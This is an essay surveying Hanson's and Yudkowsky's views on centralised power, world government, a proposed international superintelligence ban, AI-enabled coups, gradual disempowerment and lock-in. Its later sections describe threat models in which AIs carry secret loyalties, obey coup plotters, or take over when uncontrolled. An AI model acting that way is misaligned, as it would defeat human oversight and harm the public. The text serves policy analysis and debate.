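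Hanson was also skeptical of the popular belief that small groups can do more and more damage. He had never seen a data series showing this for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He later added a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapons' deadliness. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally deadly per dollar. A reader objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, and said that many Soviet warheads had been left unguarded.

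Hanson's data, which would be a good answer to someone who thought the danger was already growing, are a weaker answer to Bostrom. Hanson partly acknowledged this when he noted that Bostrom's paper did not claim the world was vulnerable. The discovery Bostrom imagined Szilard making would have come without any earlier trend in how much harm one person could do with glass and a battery.

Hanson's other objection was that extreme cases make bad law. Some unlikely disasters would justify more government and others less, and he thought it very hard to weigh them against each other. He recommended finding better ways to govern, so that people could have more of the benefits of government with fewer of the drawbacks, and said he had worked on this for decades.

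### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the opposite danger, totalitarianism, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), written for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom helped edit. He asked why totalitarian governments had collapsed fairly quickly and whether future ones would too.

Caplan's explanation is that a totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to people who still believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, the state has to keep up with them, so it must let future leaders learn about the outside world. Some of these future leaders lose faith in the system when they discover that people live better elsewhere. In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that the greatest technological danger was anything that made succession easier, and the greatest political danger was movement toward world government.

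A world government would remove both the comparison and the need to keep up. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global tyranny could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Its rulers could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists technologies that Caplan thought might help such a regime, including better surveillance, ways of engineering people's behavior, and longer lives for its leaders.

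Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, according to Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, considers the risk much lower.

The 5 percent estimate also covers cases where no world government ever forms, so it understates the danger of creating one. If the chance that one forms is 50 percent, the estimate implies that a world government, once formed, has a 10 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. If the chance that one forms is only 25 percent, the implied danger rises to 20 percent.

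These figures can be set against Bostrom's. Suppose that a world government would remove four-fifths of the danger from black balls, and that lasting tyranny is as bad as devastation. Let v be the chance of devastation without a world government, and t the chance that the government becomes a lasting tyranny. Then a world government is worth having if

0.8v > t.

v has to be above 12.5 percent if t is 10 percent, and above 25 percent if t is 20 percent. Nobody has good evidence about either number, so two people with the same fears could easily end up on opposite sides. Temperament could affect both estimates, as well as the assumption that the two disasters are equally bad. For a person who thought tyranny only half as bad as devastation, the threshold for v would be half as high.

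Assadi takes the dangers of competition as seriously as Alexander does, but Caplan's argument makes him wary of promoting a world government. He suggests that coordination among many powers may be more promising. So a person can fear competition without favoring a singleton, though they have fewer alternatives if they have given up on voluntary coordination.

### Hanson on world government

Hanson made his general case in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021). He listed real advantages of governing globally, including more trade and migration, more support for innovation, action on global warming and an end to wars between states. But he argued that a world government would have to hold together very different peoples, and that without outside rivals, its officials could spend their time fighting each other and suppressing dissent. It would also be a single point of failure, which would raise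 the risk of entrenched tyranny and what he called global suicide.

The risk of suicide accumulates over time. If a world government has one chance in 10,000 each year of making a decision fatal to everyone, its chance of avoiding one for 10,000 years is about 37 percent. The same arithmetic applies to Bostrom's urn, where the risk comes from inventions instead of government decisions. Independent countries also make fatal decisions, but the others survive as long as no country's weapons can destroy everyone. Bostrom feared technologies that would remove that protection.

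Hanson then added the risk of rot, observing that some systems improve with age while others decay. Life on Earth keeps accumulating innovations, but individual organisms grow old and die. Large software systems become so tangled that every change is difficult, until somebody replaces them. Legal systems also become more complicated, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires fall. For Hanson, the crucial question was whether a world government would be more like an old firm or an open industry.

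The comparison with old firms has some merit, but decay normally matters less to the larger system because something else takes over. New firms replace old ones, and new states replaced Rome. If a decayed world government collapsed, competition might likewise resume, and the damage would be temporary. A government that decays but keeps its power, as Caplan described, would be more dangerous. Hanson left open the main question of what makes some systems renew themselves, and asked whether a very simple government made of separable parts would avoid the problem. One reader suggested that a successful world government would handle threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights and leave nearly everything else to others.

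Hanson's opposition rests on several forecasts. He thinks a world government without rivals might decay or entrench itself, and he doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He also thinks a world government is likely eventually, because people seem eager to decide their future together. He therefore has a reason to warn against one even if its benefits are real.

None of these forecasts is about how fast AI will improve or how many projects will share the gains. Hanson's wariness of central power therefore does not depend on his view of foom. In 2008 it had been hard to tell whether it did.

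He later extended the argument in a way that looks more like temperament. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he recalled his earlier worries that a world government might decay, destroy itself or forbid people to colonize space. He had taken some comfort in thinking that existing kinds of government were too incompetent to run a world for long. But he had spent years promoting futarchy, a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If futarchy worked, it could make a world government competent, and a competent government with bad goals might be worse than an incompetent one. A government told to preserve itself and keep its residents happy could prevent rivals from arising while humanity lived in comfort and shrank toward extinction.

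Hanson's worries about an incompetent world government and a competent one are consistent, since bad government can fail people in either way, but he may be finding reasons for a settled aversion. Yet he wrote that a large regional futarchy with a suitable long-term goal "might be just what we need to get us to the stars", and elsewhere he had imagined a world futarchy preventing civilization from collapsing. Someone with a fixed hatred of central power would be unlikely to say that about a government much larger than any today. He seems to object most strongly to having only one government, particularly if it could stop others from leaving.

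### Whether people can think without competing

Some philosophers hoped that humanity, once reasonably safe from extinction, would pause to work out what is worth doing before taking irreversible steps such as colonizing space. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) found proposals for the pause to last centuries, tens of thousands of years, or even a million years.

Hanson thought this would need far more control over change than any familiar society has had. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* he predicted that people would grow used to a static world of discussion and come to regard it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely by vetoing every proposal to move on. The entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum reports another difficulty, that people may have to make some of the irreversible decisions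 before they can be safe.

One reader, in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, thought the real disagreement was "a fundamental values difference" rather than any of this. According to this reader, Hanson does not much want the future to be good by present human values, so he has little use for a plan to achieve that. Hanson's low opinion of a future in which humans simply continue until they die out gives this reading some support. But his prediction about vetoes would be just as worrying to someone who shared the philosophers' values, because a reflection that never ends would never put its conclusions into practice.

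The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way for people to reflect on what they want without stopping everyone else. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has an AI that earns money, provides protection and, if necessary, fights on its owner's behalf. Alice and Bob can take as long as they like to decide what they want, then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained. The plan requires AIs that remain loyal and competent. If the AIs that compete best are the ones nobody controls, Alice and Bob will have no influence left to use by the time they decide.

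Christiano guessed that each year's delay in colonizing space would reduce the future's value by about a billionth, so even a million-year delay would reduce it by only a tenth of a percent. But he saw a risk that Bob's AI might become far more powerful than Alice's while the two were still talking. They would have done better to agree at the start, before either knew who would win, to respect each other whatever happened. He worried more about persuasion, because the conversations that help people think also give rivals a chance to manipulate them.

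Wei Dai, who had proposed a period of reflection lasting thousands or millions of years, doubted that people would think well if they no longer had to compete. He argued that today's standards of evidence and argument came largely from the European Enlightenment and then spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to live as well as their rivals. Without that pressure, the standards might drift like clothing fashions, since people also use their beliefs to show loyalty or cleverness. He admitted he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but thought public argument around him was already getting worse.

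Dai thought bad reflection could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that easily avoidable mistakes would lose about 10 percent, half of which competition might save, and that harder mistakes would lose another 10 percent, most of which competition would not save. Giving up most of competition's discipline in return for peace and time to think makes sense on Christiano's figures. If Dai is right, that discipline could be very valuable, provided it rewards good reasoning, but conquest also spreads the beliefs of whoever has the better army.

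Christiano accepted that losing the discipline of competition was frightening and proposed keeping its safer forms. For example, states could compete to be good places to live without being free to conquer one another. A central authority or a coalition of the states would have to enforce that limit. A central authority would have no competitor to correct its reasoning.

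## 2023 to 2026: how both positions changed as AI advanced

Most of the earlier arguments about central power concerned a distant future. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many more people began to take very capable AI seriously, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for larger audiences. Yudkowsky had given up hope that a careful project would build a Friendly AI in time, and asked governments to stop everyone from building a superintelligence. Hanson kept defending competition among AI suppliers, but he also came to think that human culture had too little competition and began looking for ways to steer that culture.

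### From a careful project to a ban

Yudkowsky had once wanted his own institute, now called MIRI, to build the decisive AI. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in their debate, the institute was using its website in 2006 to raise money for an AI that could improve itself. By 2022 he no longer expected anybody to do this safely. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem (how to get an AI to have the goals its makers intend), "or even try very hard".

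In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. He also expected that researchers could not learn from a failed attempt, as engineers usually do, because nobody would survive it.

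He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought member countries should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

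Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky answered that he meant conventional strikes on a data center, which the allies should carry out even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce this well in advance, because he blamed both world wars partly on countries not making clear what they would fight over. He granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and called his proposal extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He called it a horrible last resort and did not expect governments to adopt it. In *A Transcription of the TED Talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he has no realistic plan and describes an international ban as his "best bad take".

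Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares makes the same case at greater length. They propose banning anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight.

This campaign has not convinced Hanson, although it is close to what he suggested in December 2008, when he asked why Yudkowsky did not concentrate on convincing others that the problem was so hard.

### What the draft agreement would control

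In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a detailed version of the ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join later. An Executive Council, with only those two members at first, would make decisions unanimously. A technical body under it would track chips, inspect facilities and keep the rules up to date. Its director could change the most important limits in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the council's approval.

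The limits count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer has to report the code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run. The technical body can pause it.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model at all. For further training of a model that already exists, the limit is 10²³.

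These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴, would have been at about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the draft allows specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move their chips to a monitored site. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that rate would need about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a small unmonitored group of chips could not easily exceed it. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracing supply chains, monitoring power use and listening to whistleblowers.

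The rules would also cover research, because better methods reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. A single discovery can lower the requirement faster. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. If research continued, the coalition would eventually have to monitor home computers.

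The draft would have governments stop people from working on certain ideas. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom perhaps thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about it, but they see no other way to make the ban last. The arithmetic supports that conclusion if the trend continues.

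Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and lose their chips. If those measures failed, members could launch limited cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to others and end the attacks once the work stopped. The council would then review whether the attacks had been necessary and proportionate.

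### How this differs from a singleton

The coalition would fall well short of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The United States and China would keep their own armies, taxes and laws. Either could veto a council decision or leave after giving 12 months' notice. If they fell out, no higher power could make them cooperate.

A country that never joined could not legally obtain advanced chips from members, and members could bomb its data centers. The coalition would claim worldwide control over AI development, as a singleton would over everything. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought treaties might provide the "stable global properties" he wanted. The draft agreement would try to establish one such property, that nobody builds a superintelligence.

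Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and concentrate computers in monitored buildings. But they think the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Their reply depends on a forecast like Yudkowsky's, in which the first superintelligence has no equal. A reader who expects many similar AIs from many suppliers would think the agreement creates more central power than it prevents.

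The draft also leaves open what happens when the ban ends. Members might lift it once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed with caution. Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, told Yudkowsky in a conversation that a pause would make a superintelligent singleton more likely, according to a notice reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The conditions for ending the ban suggest one way that could happen. If the agreement closed every independent project and then allowed a single supervised one, the first superintelligence would have no rivals. Yudkowsky could answer that rivals are no help if any of the projects would kill everyone, but that answer no longer works once somebody has solved alignment.

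### Whether lower hopes for alignment explain the change

The calculation about when a careful project should try to build a Friendly AI helps explain Yudkowsky's change of plan. With a careful takeover worth 0.3, a careless one worth 0.05 and the harm of trying at 0.02, an 8 percent chance of a takeover was enough to justify the attempt. If the careful project is now so likely to fail that its takeover is worth only 0.06, the attempt can gain at most 0.01, even if a takeover is certain. That is less than the harm, so someone whose values had not changed should now oppose the attempt.

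This agrees with the reasons Yudkowsky gives. In his TIME essay, he says that progress in AI capabilities is far ahead of progress in alignment, and that no laboratory has a workable plan. In an interview the same year, he said that nobody would solve alignment in a few years, and he hoped people would use the time to make humans more intelligent. In 2008 he had told Hanson about a similar policy without recommending it.

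Yudkowsky stopped wanting anybody to build the AI because he had little hope for alignment, but a ban must also be enforceable. During the debate he guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and possibly on one from 1996. If AI had developed that way, no treaty could have stopped it. Instead, the leading models need thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC uses. Yudkowsky can ask states to stop AI partly because his hardware forecast has so far been wrong. It may still prove right in the long run, since the drafters restrict research to keep small computers from becoming dangerous.

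Temperament seems to explain less of the change. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, Yudkowsky recalls reading as a child that all taxes are ultimately collected at gunpoint. He first took this as a libertarian lesson, and he still counts himself among "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. He now thinks lawful force differs in an important way from other violence, but in 2023 he wrote that anyone who proposes a treaty should be honest that it may starve families or kill people in a war. Someone who simply liked authority would have little reason to stress those harms.

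Yudkowsky has always wanted some rule that binds the whole world, even when he supposed that no foom was coming. That may have made a ban easier for him to accept. But he used to want an AI that would act on everybody's considered wishes, and he now wants to rely on existing governments, which he described in 2011 as tremendously bad at basic AI research. Someone attached to a single benevolent power would probably have found governments a poor substitute for such an AI.

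### Hanson's case against stopping

Hanson's forecast barely changed. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a March 2023 interview with the writer Richard Hanania, he again put the chance that a fast takeoff would end the world below 1 percent. He said the scenario required two very unusual events. One venture, too small for the world to notice, would have to outgrow everyone else before anyone could react, and its goals would have to change completely as it grew.

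He also argued that people already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, so an extra dollar earns about the same in every industry, allowing for risk. Corporations are far more capable than any individual and also improve themselves, but none has taken over the world. For one AI to do so, somebody would have to find a much easier way to improve something important, which everyone else had missed.

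Hanania pointed out that humans improve things enormously faster than chimpanzees do, so an AI might similarly outpace humans. Hanson replied that people and places already vary in intelligence, and that investors can't beat the market by picking the smartest companies. That is good evidence about differences between companies, but they all have human employees, so it is weak evidence about a difference as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

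In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, posted in April 2023, Hanson argued that most people who fear unaligned AI are really afraid of how much the future will differ from the present. He assumed that human cultures can take very different forms, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed at about the same pace as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a thousand years' worth of change would take 20 years. Even without AI, people might live to see descendants with strange values take power from them.

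Hanson acknowledged that a foom would happen faster, which he thought implausible, and that a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubted that it mattered much whether descendants were made of metal or flesh. He was more worried that voters would stop the change. He thought they had stopped nuclear energy fifty years earlier and human genetic engineering more recently, and that progress would end if they stopped every change they could see coming.

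One reader replied that "all humans die" seemed an important difference between the two futures. Another said that he and his friends, like Yudkowsky, generally welcomed new technology but feared AI for specific reasons. Hanson may be right about much of the public, but his explanation fits Yudkowsky poorly. Yudkowsky had founded an institute to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and changed his mind when he concluded that such an AI would not share human values by default.

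Hanson set out his alternative that month in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expected what he called lawful capitalism, in which many organizations would supply many AIs and test them because they would pay for their products' mistakes. As in 2008, he favored making developers liable for failures that might hurt outsiders, and perhaps requiring them to carry insurance. He also suggested that people could buy insurance that paid out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. The insurer would hold assets from around the world, so payouts wouldn't depend on whether the new industry grew in the customer's own country.

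He also considered the fear that continued change might lead civilization somewhere nobody wants. He wrote that one remedy would be to create central powers strong enough to control change worldwide and allow only what most people approved. He said this "may be a proposal worth considering", but that AI was not the fundamental problem. He was much more open to the idea than one would expect from his 2021 essays against world government and the long reflection. He did not endorse it, though, and part of his point seems to have been that anyone who wanted such powers should want them for every large change.

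### Carlsmith on otherness and control

In several posts, Hanson accused people who worry about AI of "othering" it, by which he meant treating AIs as a hostile group because they are different. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he complained that the most worried people want AIs to be far more "locked down" than they would accept for most humans or organizations.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this charge in a 2024 series of essays, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. In his reconstruction, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson disagrees on both points. If he is right, the extra fear is only favoritism toward one's own group.

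Carlsmith divides Hanson's defense of that denial into two claims. The first is that AIs will be fairly similar to us, because companies will design them to fill human jobs and the law will restrain them as it restrains people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues for this too quickly. An AI may do a human job well without having human values, and the law may not restrain AIs that have most of the physical power. He adds that some differences are good reasons for fear. For example, if Bob likes to murder, his neighbors are not bigots for keeping him away from their children.

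A reader of the essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's point, that AIs need not form one group. Intelligent people could in principle combine against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. The same might be true of AIs. Another reader answered that if none of the AIs cared about humans, the result for humans might be much the same even if the AIs didn't unite. Both could be right, since AIs that fight one another may still all take from the weakest party.

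Hanson's second claim, which Carlsmith finds more interesting, is that future humans will be much less like us than people suppose. Hanson thinks people's values changed mainly through competition, chance and new technology, not because people reasoned their way to better ones, and that these forces will go on changing them faster. Carlsmith says that if this is true, and future people would eventually care about things as worthless to us as paperclips, anyone who wants the future to be good would have a reason to exert more control over future humans as well as AIs.

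Hanson's facts could also support the conclusion he most wanted to avoid, that people should worry about both AIs and their own descendants. He had hoped to show that people should worry about AIs no more than they worry about their descendants.

Carlsmith is uneasy about that conclusion. He asks whether someone who steers the values of future people is playing God, or Stalin. He considers Hanson's reminder that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves, but thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that produced them. Even future beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. A better test is whether the Greeks, after careful thought, would be glad they had not made us more Greek. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would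 have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't give this answer if he denies that reason had much to do with the change. He would have to say that the Greeks would still be horrified after careful thought, and that we should copy their restraint anyway. Carlsmith doesn't see why anyone would do that. But he still feels some discomfort about controlling future people's values, and thinks alignment researchers should too. He also distinguishes shaping which people will exist from brainwashing people who already do, and says a good future should leave room for moral progress.

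### Cultural drift

Hanson's later work goes partway toward the conclusion Carlsmith described. Since about 2024 his main subject has been cultural drift, meaning cultural change that no longer helps a people survive and grow in number. The long interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* includes the line "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it".

In Hanson's account, cultures once evolved much as species do. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed many of those that adopted harmful customs. National governments merged them into a few hundred cultures, and educated elites around the world now share a single one. People are now too rich, healthy and peaceful for cultures to die often. Meanwhile, the economy has been changing living conditions quickly, and admired activists have pushed through large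 cultural changes for reasons that have little to do with survival.

An invented example shows why the number of cultures matters. Suppose 100 cultures each change at random by one step per generation, with equal chances of getting better or worse. If copies of the more successful half replace the other half each generation, the average culture improves by almost one step per generation. A single world culture that changes in the same way has no rivals to replace it. After 100 generations it will be, on average, about eight steps from where it began, and as likely to be worse as better. If most random changes are harmful, it will probably be much worse.

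Hanson had usually written calmly about value drift, treating it as a result of competition, but cultural drift worries him because competition has weakened. He doesn't object to future people having different values unless those values would lead their civilization to decline. He applies a similar test to AI. The title of Faggella's interview, *Robin Hanson - A Successor Must be Adaptive*, sums up what he wants from whatever replaces humanity.

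In *The End of Culture*, Hanson says people could restart the old process by letting civilization collapse or by dividing the world into many isolated societies, but he calls these options terrible or infeasible. He writes that the most promising remedies all replace accidental variation and selection with "deliberate steering". People would have to learn how to manage a culture, perhaps by practicing on companies, whose cultures also decay. They would need more competent governments, such as the futarchies he had long promoted, or governments run for profit. They would also have to care more about whether their culture can survive.

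Hanson thinks the last step is the hardest. Because few people value the long-term survival of their group for its own sake, he suggests giving governments concrete goals that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people live in space. For small groups, markets could estimate how well each would do in the distant future, and leaders would earn rewards when the estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell.

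Hanson therefore now accepts deliberate, large-scale direction of culture, but not by a single authority. His proposals could work in many separate communities, and the leaders would answer to markets that might punish mistakes. He also offers a route with no central direction, in which people remove most limits on capitalism and let it run everything, including fertility and government. He observes that capitalism already runs most of the AI world, so cultural drift might end soon after AIs replaced humans in the economy.

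One of Hanson's readers raised a difficulty with his plan for steering. A company can decide who belongs to it, who leads it and what it is for, but a modern society cannot easily agree on who should steer or what should count as success. Hanson's own earlier warning about a competent world government with bad goals also applies, so he needs either many governments or great confidence in the goal.

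Hanson's views have changed, but he wants direction for a purpose Yudkowsky would not share. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to find out what people would want after learning more and thinking longer, even if competition would never produce it. Hanson wants institutions that make people choose roughly what would have survived competition. His position on this subject seems to reflect a dislike of control less than a willingness to trust the results of competition over his own values. That willingness could come from temperament or from studying societies that failed.

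Hanson was still working on these questions in the autumn of 2026. Most of the dozen posts he published between 18 September and 26 October were about culture or morality. In *Directed Culture Trials* he warned that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. Only one title, *Don't Other AIs*, mentioned AI, and it repeated his advice from 2023.

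### The 2008 forecasts in late 2026

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores several predictions from the debate against what happened over roughly the next 15 years. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project that tried to create intelligence by typing in millions of facts, which Hanson had found promising. He was also right that AI would probably arrive before ems. Hanson was right that AI projects would settle on similar designs and easily use one another's results, and that computing power would matter a great deal. The review gives Hanson a slight advantage overall.

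The forecasts Hanson got right bear directly on whether one project will get far ahead of the rest. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AIs to be so different from one another that an improvement to one would hardly help another. Since then nearly everyone has adopted the transformer, and a better version of it helps with speech, images and text. Researchers can also merge two related image generators by averaging their internal numbers.

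But AI arrived before ems, which weakens Hanson's reassurance. He expected ems to share many human values because they would be copies of people. Today's AIs are not copies of people, so his case now relies much more on law and training. In 2023 he still thought ems might one day do many tasks more cheaply than AIs, which would make some fears about AI less serious.

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and the best openly released Chinese models are some months behind. MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This supports Hanson's forecast of many closely matched competitors. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast, because he expected progress to look ordinary until some AI passed a threshold, so projects could be closely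 matched until shortly before one of them took over.

The clearest support for Yudkowsky's forecast is that AI has begun to help improve AI. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Some independent forecasters gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues thought such automation might create a feedback loop that produces a substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Yudkowsky described this feedback in 2008, but so far it has appeared in very large companies rather than in a small basement project.

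Hanson also expected machines to help improve machines. He told Hanania that people "use code to improve code" whenever they can, along with everything else. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the gains would stay with one developer. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and doubles its speed. If the second company never does the same, after a year the first will be ahead by 18 months of progress at the original speed. If the second company doubles its speed six months after the first, it will stay six months behind. The gap in ability will double and then stop growing.

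Faster progress at the frontier is consistent with both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's pictures, so the cause matters. Tillman (2026) links a general rise in the pace of AI progress to the adoption of a method in which models use more computing power when answering a problem. Such gains favor Hanson's picture because every laboratory can copy the method.

Neither man appears to have said that any of this changed which future he prefers. Yudkowsky says he came to support a ban because of the lack of progress on alignment. He would want the ban whether one company led or ten were tied, since he expects a superintelligence from any of them to kill everyone. Hanson turned toward steering culture because of his study of declining competition among human societies, a reason that would have held even if AI had made no progress since 2008.

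## 2024 to 2026: who wants AI power concentrated or dispersed, and why

Since 2024, heads of AI companies, members of Congress and many others besides Hanson and Yudkowsky have had to decide how centralized they want power over AI to be. Researchers have described two dangers that seem to call for opposite policies. A small group might use AI to seize power, which is a reason to spread AI widely, but people might also lose their influence through ordinary competition, which is a reason to restrain the competitors.

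### Coups that need few people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argued that advanced AI could remove an old protection against tyrants. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him and civil servants to carry out his orders, and he falls if enough of them refuse. He would no longer need their consent once AI could do their jobs.

The summary of *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies. The head of an organization might replace its staff with AIs loyal to him personally. Someone might train a secret loyalty into an AI that armies or ministries then adopt without knowing. Or a few officials might get exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson told Wiblin (2025), in *Tom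 Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, that a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces, and that an elected leader might use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

Most of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose divide power or expose its misuse. AI projects would audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the best of them with several parties. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If each of three suppliers had a 5 percent chance of selling a disloyal system, and a coup needed all three, the chance of a coup would be only about 1 in 8,000. But the chance that at least one system was disloyal would rise to 14 percent, so the government would need to be able to contain one. The suppliers would also have to be independent, and they would not be if they had all copied the same compromised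 model.

A successful coup of this kind requires AI that obeys the plotters. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one told to seize power for the plotters will take over itself. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought attempted coups would make this outcome more likely, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could hardly ask others to watch it. How much someone fears a coup therefore depends partly on their technical forecast about alignment.

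### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any hostile AI or sudden leap in ability. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, who can quit, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these roles, organizations that rely on it outcompete those that keep relying on people. Losses in one area then weaken people elsewhere. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies have more money to spend on influencing it.

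*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. No single system causes the disaster, so according to the paper, much of the protection would probably come from how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

Hanson had forecast much of this in 1994, but it didn't alarm him because he expected people to live off their property. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they could, since people may be unable to make the state protect what they own once it no longer needs them.

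*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism seems fair, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote. In the November 2026 American elections, candidates for governor who had promised tougher data center rules won in states from Texas to Ohio, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). But a country that slows AI alone may fall behind others, so Kulveit and colleagues want international coordination as well as regulation.

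Reducing one danger can increase the other. With more independent projects, no group can easily monopolize the best AI, but each project has more rivals to keep up with. If, for illustration, the chance of a seizure of power is 16 percent divided by the number of equal projects, and the chance of a gradual loss is 1 percent multiplied by that number, the combined risk is lowest with four projects, at 8 percent. Someone who accepts the same forecasts but thinks a seizure is four times as bad as a gradual loss would prefer eight projects.

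The dangers of a coup and of a state that neglects its citizens both arise because AI makes people's cooperation unnecessary, so some measures could reduce both. A law that kept human soldiers and judges in their jobs would make a coup harder and give the state a continuing reason to care about its citizens. It would also be expensive, and a country that replaced its soldiers with AI might defeat one that kept them.

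### How AI could make an arrangement last

Either outcome would be worse if nobody could reverse it. Carl Shulman, who had argued with Hanson in 2008, co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). The paper concluded that using AI to preserve an institution and its values for millions of years would become feasible once AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It did not claim that such preservation was likely.

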